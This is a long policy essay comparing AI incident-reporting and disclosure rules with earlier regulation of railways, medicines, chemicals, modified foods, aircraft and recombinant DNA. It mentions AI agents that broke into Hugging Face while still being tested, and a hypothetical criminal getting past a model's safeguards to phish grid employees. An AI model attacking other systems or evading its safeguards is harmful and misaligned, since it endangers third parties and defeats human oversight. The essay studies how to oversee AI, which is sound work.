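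Participation has stayed high although no rule requires it. In guidance for its members, the American Seed Trade Association (ASTA, 2026) says that nearly all food crops containing genes from other species have gone through consultation, about 200 in total. One reason is that a completed consultation could help a company in a lawsuit. Cochran, in *Premarket Notice Concerning Bioengineered Foods*, describes it as a credential showing that the developer has met the "prevailing standard of care".

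Some developers complain that the voluntary consultation process has become "a de facto requirement", according to NSCEB's *The Future of Biotechnology Regulation* (2026), a staff paper from a commission that Congress created to strengthen American biotechnology. The paper recommends limiting consultations to crops with plausible food safety risks.

The voluntary scheme has worked less well for crops that are not yet ready for sale. In 2006 the FDA invited developers to submit new proteins for an early safety check while the plants were still in field trials, in case material from the trials got into the food supply. By late 2008 it had done seven checks. It relied on developers to come forward, although the Department of Agriculture reviewed every field trial application and could have told the FDA which ones were suitable. The FDA had also promised to put the submissions online, but GAO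 found that it lacked the resources to do so.

### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources. In 1973 a team led by Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed that bacteria would copy such DNA as they multiplied. That June, biologists at a conference worried that bacteria carrying, for example, genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. They asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the danger.

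In July 1974, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other gave them DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer. The request had no legal force, but scientists generally followed it.

About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what should follow the moratorium. They agreed to resume most experiments under precautions that matched the estimated risk, and to keep postponing the most dangerous ones. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American biomedical research, issued detailed guidelines based on this approach on 23 June 1976.

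The guidelines set four levels of laboratory containment, from an ordinary bench to a sealed facility. For some experiments, scientists also had to use weakened bacteria. One category of these bacteria required that no more than one in 100 million be able to maintain the inserted DNA outside special laboratory conditions. A local committee and NIH reviewed the precautions for funded work before it began.

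These rules bound only institutions that took NIH money, though other federal agencies applied them to their own grants. A company that paid for its own research could legally ignore them. Boyer had co-founded such a company, Genentech, two months before the guidelines appeared. In 1977, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made similar rules binding on everyone within its limits. Congress considered more than a dozen bills to do the same nationally but passed none. Many scientists lobbied against them, and the experiments had hurt nobody. NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1978.

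The gap mattered less once companies had products to sell. The first, human insulin made by bacteria, was a medicine, so it needed FDA approval, which it got in 1982. The first widely noticed death came in 1999, when 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial. NIH then discovered that researchers running similar trials had reported only 39 of 691 serious adverse events to it on time, which showed that someone has to check whether researchers meet a funder's conditions.

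### Railways

From October 1840, British railway companies had to give the Board of Trade a month's notice before opening a line. Executive Order 14409 has a window of about the same length for government access, but everything a developer does under it is voluntary. The board could not delay an opening, no matter how dangerous the line was. It could, however, reject a company's bylaws, which the UK Parliament required companies to submit two months before they took effect.

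In June 1842 the board's vice-president told the House of Commons that railway companies had always followed its suggestions, according to Hansard, the record of debates. He was arguing against giving the board one further compulsory power. But the next month Parliament allowed the board to postpone railway openings.

A company now had to give a month's notice before opening a passenger line, and ten days' notice that the line was ready for inspection. An inspector could report that opening it would endanger the public because the works were incomplete or the company lacked the means to run it properly. The board could then postpone the opening for up to a month, and do so again after each further inspection. A company that opened anyway owed £20 a day. Parliament protected companies from unexplained delays by making an order binding only if it came with a copy of the inspector's report.

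The inspectors used this power. In an 1858 report, one of them told the Board of Trade that the line between Comber and Ballynahinch in Ireland was too incomplete to open safely. He had also heard that the company had believed it was allowed to build a level crossing at one road until someone compared the plans with the Act authorising the line.

### New chemicals

Mercury waste from a chemical plant poisoned thousands of people around Minamata in Japan, where doctors recognised the disease in 1956. In the United States, concern grew in the 1970s about industrial chemicals, particularly PCBs, which were used in electrical equipment and persisted in rivers and fish. Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in October 1976, and from July 1979 it required companies to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before making a new chemical.

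The company had to hand over any safety data it had, but it did not have to produce any. The EPA estimated that only about 15% of notices included health or safety tests. The agency's scientists mostly had to predict a chemical's effects from those of similar molecules. The EPA could extend the review to 180 days. It could also restrict a chemical while the company gathered more evidence, but first it had to show that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk or that many people would be exposed to it. This was hard to show without data, so companies had a reason not to test. Still, the reviews led to some reduction in risk for more than 3,500 of the about 32,000 chemicals submitted by 2005.

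In June 2016 Congress strengthened the duty. The EPA must now make a finding on each new chemical's risk before the company can start production. Several states had begun to ban individual chemicals, and the EU had required companies to supply safety data since 2007. Chemical manufacturers supported a stronger federal law partly because it would limit the variety of state rules and reassure customers. No single disaster prompted the change. The EPA has often missed its 90-day deadline since then, and companies must wait to start production when it does.

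### Medicines from 1938

Elixir Sulfanilamide was a liquid form of an early antibacterial drug. In 1937 its maker, the S. E. Massengill Company, dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but did not test its safety, and no law required it to. The medicine killed more than 100 people within weeks, many of them children.

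The FDA sent almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to recover the remaining bottles. They could seize the product only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. If the company had called it a solution, the sale would have been legal.

Congress had already been considering a new drug law for four years. *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, by Cavers, counts five years and one day between the first bill and the last legislative step. Cavers writes that there was seldom reason to doubt that some law would pass, and that supporters fought mainly to stop opponents from removing its important provisions. Early drafts would have let officials act against an unsafe drug as misbranded. After the deaths, Congress went further and required a review before sale.

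The *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*, which became U.S. law on 25 June 1938, required a company to file an application with the results of its safety tests before selling a new drug. The application took effect automatically 60 days after filing unless the FDA refused it or postponed the date, to no later than 180 days after filing. The FDA could refuse if the tests were inadequate or did not show that the drug was safe.

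A company could market its product if the FDA did not object within 60 days. The FDA's official history calls this pre-market approval, which slightly overstates the requirement. The American AI Security Act would set a similar default for AI models.

The weakness of this arrangement became clear after Richardson-Merrell applied in September 1960 to sell thalidomide in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the safety evidence incomplete. Each time the company submitted more, a new 60-day period began and she had to object again. A busier or more trusting reviewer could have let the drug onto the market by missing one of these deadlines. Kelsey held out until late 1961, when German doctors linked the drug to birth defects.

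### Medicines after 1962

Senator Estes Kefauver began investigating the drug industry in 1959. His colleagues had already weakened his reform bill when Kelsey's story reached the newspapers in July 1962, and Congress passed a much stronger version that October. The FDA's historians write that the 1938 law, like other public health bills before and after it, reached the president only after a medical disaster.

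The amendments ended approval by default. The FDA had 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing, but if it missed that deadline, the company still had to wait. Congress also required drugs to be effective as well as safe. This requirement came from Kefauver's earlier concern that companies were charging high prices for drugs that did little good. Thalidomide was a poor argument for it, because thalidomide was a safety problem and the existing safety review had kept it off the American market.

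The new standard also applied to drugs already on sale. The FDA had experts review about 3,400 products that it had cleared for safety since 1938, and eventually judged roughly 1,000 of them ineffective. In one case that reached the U.S. Supreme Court, the FDA had withdrawn a company's applications for products containing a citrus extract because the company had submitted no "adequate and well controlled investigations" of their effectiveness. The company argued that an exemption for older drugs protected it, but it did not offer the missing studies.

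Fewer new drugs reached the American market in the decade after the 1962 law, and economists still disagree about how much of the fall it caused. By the 1980s, reviews commonly took more than two years. Congress responded in 1992 by letting the FDA charge companies fees and use the money to hire reviewers, and reviews became much faster. Critics say that an agency that depends on companies' fees may become too eager to please them.

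### Aircraft

The Air Commerce Act of 1926 required the US government to publish the causes of air accidents and to judge whether aircraft were fit to fly. Under the Act, the Department of Commerce began issuing type certificates, which approve a design and cover every aircraft built to it. The first went to a small biplane, the Buhl Airster, in March 1927. At first, the federal rules did not apply to all private flying or flights within a single state.

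A manufacturer submitted drawings and strength calculations for an aircraft, and government staff inspected and flew the aircraft. There was no fixed waiting period and no approval by default. Manufacturers had asked for federal rules, and they accepted this strict system from the start.

Certification still depends on what the manufacturer reveals, so a regulator with full power to refuse a product may approve it if the manufacturer leaves out the reason to refuse. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017, and two crashes then killed 346 people. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the flight-control software involved in the crashes.

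### Standards that a regulator can measure

An approval system needs a standard for what evidence from a company is enough. Without one, a cautious official can always ask for another test, and a company that is refused can plausibly call the decision arbitrary.

The standard test for a new medicine is the controlled trial. Researchers typically divide patients at random into two groups, give the new drug to one and a dummy pill or an existing treatment to the other, and compare the results. Then they calculate how likely a difference that large would be by chance alone. The FDA has usually wanted two successful trials. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing beneficial in one trial, its chance of doing so in two independent trials is 0.025 × 0.025, or 1 in 1,600.

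Trials are worse at finding rare harms. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, it could still plausibly affect as many as one patient in 1,000. So regulators also need reports after a medicine goes on sale, such as those collected by Britain's Yellow Card scheme.

Aircraft engineers can measure strength more directly. Under current American rules, an airliner's structure must withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service, for at least three seconds, without failing. Since the First World War, military engineers had tested wings by loading them with sandbags until they broke, so officials in the 1920s did not have to invent a test.

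Regulators demanded looser proof in the other cases. British railway inspectors examined a finished line and relied on their engineering judgement, which suited a product that stayed in one place. The FDA compares a modified food with its ordinary counterpart, looking for changes in nutrients, natural toxins and allergens. The test is quite practical but shows only that the food is as safe as something people already eat. A new chemical is harder to judge, because it may end up in paint, toys or drinking water, and "unreasonable risk" depends on its uses as well as its toxicity. A medicine, by contrast, comes to the regulator with a stated purpose, dose and group of patients, so officials can weigh its known benefits and harms.

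A law can require disclosure before there is a settled standard for the evidence. Controlled trials became common only after the Second World War, and the 1938 law required only evidence of safety from whatever methods were reasonably available. By 1962 controlled trials were familiar, so Congress could require them.

### Why some duties hardened

| Technology | First commercial use | First widely noticed disaster | First compulsory disclosure before release | First regular government publication |
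|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified foods (US) | 1994 | None with confirmed illness; recalls in 2000 | None for food safety in general | By 2001 |
| Recombinant DNA (US) | 1982 | 1999 | 1976, for federally funded laboratories | Late 1970s |
| Railways (Britain) | 1825 | 1830 | 1840 | Early 1840s |
| New chemicals (US) | 19th century | 1956, in Japan | 1979 | 1979 |
| Medicines (US) | Long before any regulator | 1937 | 1938 | By 1980 |
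| Aircraft (US) | 1914 | 1908 | 1927 | Late 1920s |

The row for medicines leaves out vaccines and similar products, which have needed a federal licence since a 1902 law. Congress passed the law after a contaminated diphtheria treatment killed 13 children in St Louis.

The clearest difference between medicines and modified foods is that medicines caused visible deaths. More than 100 people died after taking one company's product, so nobody could seriously dispute the cause. The nearest equivalent for modified foods was StarLink, a corn that the EPA had approved only for animal feed, which was found in taco shells in 2000. Companies recalled hundreds of products, but blood tests on people who reported allergic reactions found no sign that the corn had caused them. The changes that followed were narrow. According to GAO, the EPA stopped approving crops for animal feed alone and required developers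 of pest-resistant crops to supply a quick test for detecting the modified gene.

But deaths do not explain all of these rules. The recombinant DNA rules came before anyone had been hurt, and Congress strengthened the chemicals law without a new disaster. In both 1938 and 1962, the deaths helped because a bill was already in Congress. They determined how strong the bill was and when it passed, but people had already spent years writing it and arguing for it.

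The availability of agreed tests is a poor explanation for the difference between the two cases, because the FDA and developers had workable methods for checking modified foods by the mid-1990s, as the Brazil nut case shows. A shortage of staff is not a convincing explanation either. The FDA held about 200 consultations in three decades, or six or seven a year, and a compulsory rule would have added few because nearly all developers were already taking part.

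Industry's wish for reassurance helped to produce binding rules for aircraft, and it made the biotechnology industry willing to accept compulsory notice in 2001. But consultation already gave food companies much of the reassurance they wanted, and nearly all of them took part, which made a rule look unnecessary. Massengill had no comparable scheme to join, and a company that had not tested its own medicine might well have stayed out of one anyway. If one food developer had skipped consultation and sold something that made people ill, the FDA would have found its rule much easier to defend.

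Politics may also have played a part, since the proposal came out at the very end of one administration and the next had no particular reason to finish it. The public record does not show how much politics mattered compared with the FDA's stated view that voluntary notice was enough.

The FDA's consultation programme is voluntary, but American developers of modified crops face other rules that are binding. The Department of Agriculture controls field trials, and the EPA regulates plants that make their own pesticides. According to NSCEB, farmers often cannot plant a new crop until the main importing countries have approved it, because a foreign port might reject a shipment that contains it. The food safety check can therefore be compulsory in practice for a crop that American farmers want to export.

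## Whether AI institutions have developed faster

A defender of current AI policy could argue as follows:

1. Governments imposed duties to report incidents and to disclose information before release sooner after AI's start than they did for earlier technologies.
2. These duties, and the bodies that administer them, are the same kind of institution as the earlier ones.
3. The governance of AI is therefore developing unusually fast.

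The dates support the claim that AI institutions developed faster than those for most of the earlier technologies, although how much faster depends on what counts as the start of AI. The claim that they resemble the earlier institutions is much weaker. Governments do not publish most of what AI companies report to them, and no AI developer needs routine permission to release a model, whereas American aircraft makers have needed a certificate since 1927.

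### How long each technology waited

The table shows the intervals, in years, between the four dates for each technology. A minus sign means that the duty or the publication came first. The AI rows use the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 as the starting point and the Hugging Face breach of July 2026 as the first widely noticed disaster, although "disaster" is a loose term for a breach that injured nobody.

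| Technology and duty | First commercial use to compulsory duty | First disaster to compulsory duty | First commercial use to regular government publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways, Britain: accident reports, notice of new lines | 15 | 10 | About 16 |
| Aviation, US: published causes of accidents | 12 | 18 | About 14 |
| Aviation, US: certificates for new designs | 13 | 19 | About 14 |
| Nuclear power, US: general rules on event reports | 23 | 1 | 18 |
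| Computer security, US: notice of data breaches in California | 52 | 15 | 37 |
| New chemicals, US: notice before production | At least 79 | 23 | At least 79 |
| Medicines, Britain: adverse reactions | Centuries | 10 | Centuries |
| Medicines, US: safety evidence before sale | Centuries | 1 | Centuries |
| Modified foods, US: notice before sale | No general duty after 32 | No comparable disaster | 7 or less |
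| Recombinant DNA, US: review of funded experiments | −6 | −23 | About −4 |
| Automated vehicles, US: crash reports | −4 in California, 3 federally | −4 in California, 3 federally | −3 in California, 4 federally |
| AI, US: disclosure under the order of October 2023, since revoked | 0.9 | −2.7 | None yet |
| AI, EU: incident reports, notices of powerful models | 2.7 | −0.9 | None yet |

Counted this way, AI is among the faster cases but not the fastest. It became subject to a compulsory duty sooner than railways, aviation, nuclear power, computer security or industrial chemicals did, but recombinant DNA and California's self-driving cars had rules before anyone sold a product.

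AI institutions are not yet ahead of those for earlier technologies in publishing lessons from incidents. No government regularly publishes what it learns from AI incident reports, and California's first annual summary is not due until 2027, more than four years after ChatGPT's release.

The comparison may understate how quickly governments acted on AI. Historians write about reporting systems that exist, so the table mostly omits products that never got one. Including them would make the typical wait longer.

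### When did AI start?

AI policy looks fastest when measured from ChatGPT's launch. The EU's reporting duty took effect 32 months later, in August 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect after 37 months, in January 2026. But companies were already paying for general-purpose models before ChatGPT. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, which could write text and answer questions, in 2020, about five years before the EU duty.

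Five years is the fairer figure because the other rows count from first commercial use. The count for British railways starts in 1825, with the first passenger line to use locomotives, not in the year trains became famous.

GPT-3 should count as an early form of the technology, even though it was weak by later standards. It took about 3 × 10^23 computing operations to train, roughly a thirtieth of the EU's threshold for a powerful model, so one could argue that the technology the law regulates began only with GPT-4 in March 2023. But a history of railways would include the locomotives of 1825, even though they were feeble by the standards of 1840.

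A third possible starting point is 2012, when a neural network from the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Its method, deep learning, underlies today's models. The EU duty came about 13 years after that result.

The starting date for aviation is just as open to choice. The American duty to publish the causes of accidents came 12 years after the first scheduled airline in 1914, but 23 years after the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903. AI looks slightly slower than aviation if we count from the deep learning results of 2012 and the first scheduled airline, but more than eight times as fast if we count from ChatGPT and the Wright brothers' flight.

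The results are more consistent when the starting points match, with AI roughly twice as fast as aviation on both measures. AI took 13 years to get from technical breakthrough to duty, and aviation took 23. From first paid service to duty, AI took about five years and aviation took 12.

The comparison also depends on the end date chosen. The AI Office could not fine anyone for breaking the EU duty until August 2026, six years after GPT-3 went on sale. President Biden's order of October 2023 came 11 months after ChatGPT, but his successor revoked it within 15 months. The 1926 date is also generous to aviation, because the duty to publish the causes of accidents fell on the government, not the airlines.

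### Are they the same kind of institution?

The table shows how four AI bodies and three precedents score on the five marks of an institution. The precedents' scores are for their first years, because it would be unfair to compare a body that is two or three years old with today's FDA.

| Scheme | Compulsory | Standing body | Funded | Independent of industry | Output public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
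| California's emergency office, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No; summary due in 2027 |
| EU AI Office, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No duty to publish reports |
| CAISSI, 2026 | No | Yes | Thinly | In doubt | Not since June 2026 |
| UK AISI, 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | Partly; needs developers' consent | Yes, selectively |
| British railways, from 1840 | Yes, on request | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, mainly statistics |
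| US aviation, from 1926 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but also ran the airways | Statistics, few findings |
| US medicines, from 1938 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

None of the AI schemes is both compulsory and public. The bodies that can demand reports keep them confidential, and the British institute, which publishes, depends on developers to let it test their models. The early railway and aviation schemes were both compulsory and public, if imperfectly. The AI Office looks more like the FDA of 1938, which also received safety evidence in confidence. But the FDA could refuse a medicine before it went on sale.

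The AI schemes have other weaknesses, and early versions of the older institutions shared some of them, including narrow coverage. According to state officials, California's SB 53 did not require a report of the Hugging Face breach, the most notorious AI incident of 2026. The early railway returns also had gaps, particularly for injured workers, but the board's powers clearly covered the crashes that alarmed the Victorian public.

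Oversight of earlier technologies also suffered setbacks like the revocation of the 2023 executive order on AI. President Roosevelt abolished the independent Air Safety Board after two years, and NIH began relaxing its rules on recombinant DNA two years after issuing them.

Precedents are harder to find for government testing that depends on the consent of the company being tested. Railway inspectors could enter any line in 1840, but UK AISI could not require Anthropic to provide access to Mythos 5.1. The Associated Press contrasts AI testing with that of the American road safety regulator, which crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access to their models or choose not to use outside evaluators at all.

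CAISI's budget of $10 million a year also looks small compared with the resources of earlier institutions. In 1937 the FDA could send more than 200 inspectors and chemists to track down a single medicine. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which suggests that the industry does not see a stronger tester purely as a threat.

The comparison therefore holds reasonably well for the EU's reporting duty and fairly well for California's. It fails for the US federal system, which has a standing body but no reporting duty for it to enforce. GovAI finds that current rules do not reliably ensure that developers report serious incidents, that anyone independent investigates them, or that the industry learns from them. Introducing a reporting duty in five years is an achievement, but a duty that misses the main incidents accomplishes less than the railway returns did.

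### Speed measured against growth

Counting in years assumes that every technology changes at the same pace. If AI changes much faster than railways did, a law that takes five years could still be late.

METR measures the progress of AI agents by their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. Several estimates from 2026 suggest that this horizon doubles about every four months. UK AISI estimated 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, using METR's stricter version, which requires a model to succeed 80% of the time. Anthropic gave "roughly every four months" in *When AI builds itself*.

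The 84 days that passed before Australia learned of the Medicare intrusion amount to about 0.7 of a doubling at that rate:

84 days ÷ 122 days ≈ 0.7, and 2^0.7 ≈ 1.6

By the time the email arrived, the best agents could handle tasks about 60% longer than they could at the time of the intrusion. METR's January 2026 table gave a shorter doubling time of 89 days since 2024. At that rate, the length of tasks they could handle would have almost doubled during the delay.

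By the same arithmetic, reporting deadlines seem to be a small part of the problem. California's 15-day deadline is about an eighth of the doubling time. Legislation takes much longer. Governor Hochul signed New York's law in March 2026, and it takes effect nine months later, long enough for the horizon to grow almost fivefold. The EU duty began a year before its enforcement did, which was long enough for three doublings, or an eightfold increase.

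The time horizon measures success on test tasks, mostly in software, and provides little direct evidence about danger. METR also considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody can be sure that the trend continued through 2026. Delay causes some harms that don't depend on how fast AI improves. For example, a victim whose server logs expire after 60 days loses the evidence in them.

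Time horizons also can't be measured for locomotives, so comparing AI with earlier technologies requires a measure that exists for both. The most obvious is the number of people using them.

American airlines carried fewer than 6,000 passengers in 1926 and about 173,000 in 1929, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, which Congress created for the anniversary of powered flight. That is at least a 29-fold increase in three years, or slightly more than a tripling each year. The growth continued into the Depression. According to *The 1931 Aircraft Year Book*, an industry publication, passenger numbers and other measures of traffic in 1930 were two to three times their 1929 peak.

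Sam Altman announced 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025. The number slightly less than tripled each year, on average. By these figures, American airlines in the late 1920s grew at least as fast as ChatGPT did after its first year.

The comparison leaves out ChatGPT's first 12 months, when it grew from nothing to 100 million weekly users, which no airline has come close to matching. It also starts American aviation from a tiny base. Even in 1929, airlines carried only about one passenger for every 700 Americans, counting repeat travellers more than once, whereas 800 million people are about a tenth of the world's population. Technologies with similar growth rates can therefore differ vastly in how many people a failure might affect.

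But the passenger figures undermine the claim that AI's growth is unprecedented, and they make AI's head start look smaller. Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926, at the beginning of the boom. When the EU's duty began in August 2025, ChatGPT already had around 700 million weekly users. AI got its rules in fewer years than aviation did, but only after it had reached far more users.

### Collingridge's dilemma

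Earlier government action is not necessarily better. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Society can most easily control a technology in its early stages, but nobody then knows enough about its harmful consequences to justify controlling it. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

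*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 manufacturers could easily have changed its design, but nobody could foresee how leaded petrol or mass traffic would affect the air. By the time later generations could see the damage clearly, so many other things depended on the car that changing it meant changing them too.

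Collingridge thought prediction hopeless, so he advised people to make decisions whose mistakes they could discover quickly and undo easily. He called this quality "corrigibility".

Incident reporting fits that advice well because it costs far less than a ban, leaves the technology free to develop, and should reveal mistakes. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, observes that a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it and build it into social and economic life. Incident reports can record those effects as they appear, and testing before release is meant to find some of them sooner.

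A duty to report only actual harm loses some of this advantage, because the knowledge then comes when Collingridge expected control to be expensive.

Croy questions the whole approach because corrigibility costs money, and without being able to predict a technology's harms, people cannot judge how much to spend on it, since the mistakes might turn out to be trivial. He concludes that people can usually predict harms to some degree, so they should pursue some corrigible options without insisting that every option be corrigible.

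The case of AI supports Croy on this point. Unlike carmakers in 1908, lawmakers in 2024 could foresee some of the harm a new technology might do, even though the future was uncertain. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 described autonomous misbehaviour by a model two years before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

It is less clear whether AI has already become too difficult to control. In June 2026, the export controls on Claude Fable 5 showed that a government could still stop a leading model almost overnight. That would be harder once hospitals and banks relied on the model for everyday work. Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge also recommended keeping options open and managing how entrenched a technology becomes, and that his followers have neglected this advice. A reporting duty does not stop a hospital from depending on a single AI supplier.

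Corrigibility also has a political drawback, because officials who can easily improve a rule can usually also abolish it easily. The 2023 executive order on AI is an example.

### The pacing problem

Unlike Collingridge, who wrote about what people can know, the legal scholar Gary Marchant wrote about how slowly institutions move. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (Marchant, 2011) argued that technology was accelerating while legal oversight was, if anything, slowing down, which left some problems under outdated rules and others without any meaningful rules. The book in which the chapter appeared calls this the "pacing problem".

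He had a separate explanation for each branch of government. Legislatures can deal with only a few subjects at a time, and often prioritize one only after a disaster. Regulators must complete ever more analysis before issuing a rule. Courts follow precedent and may take years over a case. In the American antitrust case against Microsoft, the appeals court said it was judging conduct six years old, which "seems like an eternity in the computer industry".

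AI fits poorly with the part of the theory about legislatures. California enacted SB 53 a year after the veto of its predecessor, and New York and Illinois followed within ten months, all without a disaster to prompt them. The part about regulators has held up better, given the long delay to the federal rule on reporting cyberattacks.

Part of the reason may be that SB 53 could take effect without a long rulemaking process, because the statute itself sets the deadline, the definition and the thresholds. This made the law faster to implement but also easier for changes in the technology to make outdated. In the introduction to *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), Andrew Askland describes regulations that address a "snapshot" of a technology while the technology keeps changing.

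In 1990, Congress made the mistake of tying penalties for smoggy areas to a particular limit on ozone, although the same law required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit every five years. When the agency changed the limit in 1997, the penalties no longer made sense, and years of litigation followed. California's threshold of 10^26 computing operations could become outdated in a similar way, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of less computing, but the state requires an annual report on whether to change the threshold.

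Marchant did not think that faster law was always better. Slow change gives people some certainty about what the law requires, and early rules can lock in a poor choice. American courts, for example, had to judge the safety of silicone breast implants before there was adequate evidence. One remedy he suggested is a sunset clause, which makes a law expire after a set period unless the legislature renews it. That would force lawmakers to look at AI definitions again, although legislatures often renew expiring laws without much thought.

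### Do early rules fix the wrong definitions?

The Delaney Clause shows the risk of writing definitions into law early. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals. Scientists then thought such substances were rare, but they soon found that about half of all chemicals could cause cancer in animals at very high doses, and that most natural foods contained traces of a carcinogen. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts held them to the wording, and Congress did not change it until 1996.

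SB 53 seems to fit the same pattern. Within a year of its signing, state officials decided that the best-known AI incident did not meet the law's definition, which may suggest that the legislature acted too soon.

The history of the text points to a different explanation, because SB 1047 and the early drafts of SB 53 had broader definitions. The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, also had a broader definition of a serious incident, which included events that "might have led" to harm. The final Act dropped those words.

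Lawmakers in both places gave up a definition that would have suited the incidents of 2026 better. Companies and officials had legitimate reasons to want a narrower one, including the fear of trivial reports. But the narrower definition resulted from a political compromise, and waiting another two years would not necessarily have produced a better one.

Early definitions did fail to account for harm during testing. The AI Act's exemption for research and testing made sense when people expected AI systems to cause harm while customers were using them. Few of its drafters seem to have imagined that an AI system could attack another company during a test.

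### Borrowed models and missing deaths

Lawmakers writing rules for AI incident reporting had earlier systems to draw on, while the officials who set up the railway returns of 1840 had no comparable model. New York's 72-hour deadline closely resembles the one in the federal law on cyberattacks, and people who want independent investigations of AI incidents can cite the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) as a precedent.

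Among the technologies in the table, those that went on sale after 1980 mostly got their rules quickly, with modified foods as the exception. For those that went on sale between 1825 and 1957, rules took at least 12 years. AI may be fast largely because it is recent, which weakens the argument that its speed is unusual. Its five years look much less remarkable beside automated vehicles than beside steam trains, though the sample is too small to be sure.

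Borrowing from older institutions also explains why the AI schemes are uneven. So far, they have mostly adopted the parts that a legislature can quickly write into a statute, such as deadlines. Legislatures cannot copy the NTSB's trained investigators or the trust that airlines developed in them over decades.

The second column of figures in the interval table shows that most of the duties came after a disaster, which broadly fits the common view that safety rules follow deaths. The reviews of recombinant DNA, California's rule for self-driving cars and the AI duties came before any disaster, so AI belongs to a small group of technologies for which governments acted on a forecast.

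Lawmakers deserve credit for acting before a disaster, but the lack of one may also explain why they demanded so little. Without an event like the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths, a legislature has to persuade companies to accept costs to prevent harms that have not happened. The precedents suggest that if a frontier model caused many deaths, the existing laws would become stricter within a year or two. They give less reason to expect that anyone would have thought through the new rules beforehand, unless the bills were already in circulation.

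### The argument from similarity

Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, argues that AI's institutions should resemble the older ones. He proposes a compulsory American system and justifies each part of it by pointing to an equivalent in nuclear power, aviation or research on dangerous organisms. He calls these fields and frontier AI "security-critical" because the worst events in each could kill thousands of people within months.

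His system has four steps:

1. Before releasing a model to the public, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk to national security.
2. The developer must report any event that weakens a claim in that case, within 24 hours of discovering it.
3. A government agency coordinates an emergency response if one is necessary.
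4. The agency investigates the cause, with access to the model, and can order all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

Ortega imagines a criminal who uses a model to write convincing fake messages to employees of an electricity grid operator. The developer had claimed that users could not get around the model's safeguards. The criminal's success weakens that claim, so the developer must report the incident even if no one loses power. The agency warns the grid operator, works out how the criminal got past the safeguards, and makes other developers test for the same weakness.

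Several of the precedents are apt. NIH requires laboratories to report within 24 hours when an organism escapes containment, even if no one falls ill. After a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began research that led to new fire rules in 1980. After Three Mile Island, the NRC stationed at least two of its inspectors at every plant.

But similar dangers are weak evidence that similar institutions would help. In Ortega's account, aviation qualifies as security-critical mainly because of the attacks of 11 September 2001. The worst accident he cites, a collision in Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people. Accident reporting made flying safer by finding faults in machines and procedures, but it was not designed to stop hijackers. A government can use the possible death toll to decide how much effort a danger deserves, but not to decide which institution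 would reduce it.

The analogy also fails on who defines an incident. The NRC and the NTSB list the events that companies must report, such as a fire in flight or the activation of an emergency cooling system. Under Ortega's plan, the developer would in effect write its own list, because only events that contradict its claims would count. He acknowledges that this gives developers a reason to claim as little as possible, and suggests that the agency could review each case and insist on some broad claims. That would help, but a claim such as "no unacceptable cyber risk" defines a reportable event much less precisely than "a fire in flight" does.

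An air accident investigator may be able to trace a crash to a cracked part, but Ortega concedes that current tools cannot reliably extract the reasons for a model's decision. AI investigators do have one advantage over those in aviation, because they can rerun the same model thousands of times with small changes and see when the behaviour disappears. This can show what triggers a failure without fully explaining it.

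A regulator also needs to recognise safe behaviour. The AI researcher Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that there is no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. Older methods check only the result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight, and can miss a serious mistake it made along the way. Crash tests avoid this problem because engineers agreed long ago on what to measure.

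Ortega leaves open how the proposal would apply to models whose weights anyone can download. A regulator can order a nuclear plant to shut down but cannot recall every copy of a downloaded file. He also doesn't address whether the government would have enough technical staff, and the evidence from CAISSI in 2026 is not encouraging.

The most serious gap in his proposal became apparent only after he wrote it. His system covers models after their public release, although he notes that developers could in principle write similar cases for internal use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, in the incident that dominated the following year, were still being tested, so his system would not have covered them. The gap exists because he drew, carefully, on three industries in which the main danger comes from a working plant, a scheduled flight or a live organism, and seldom from testing the product.

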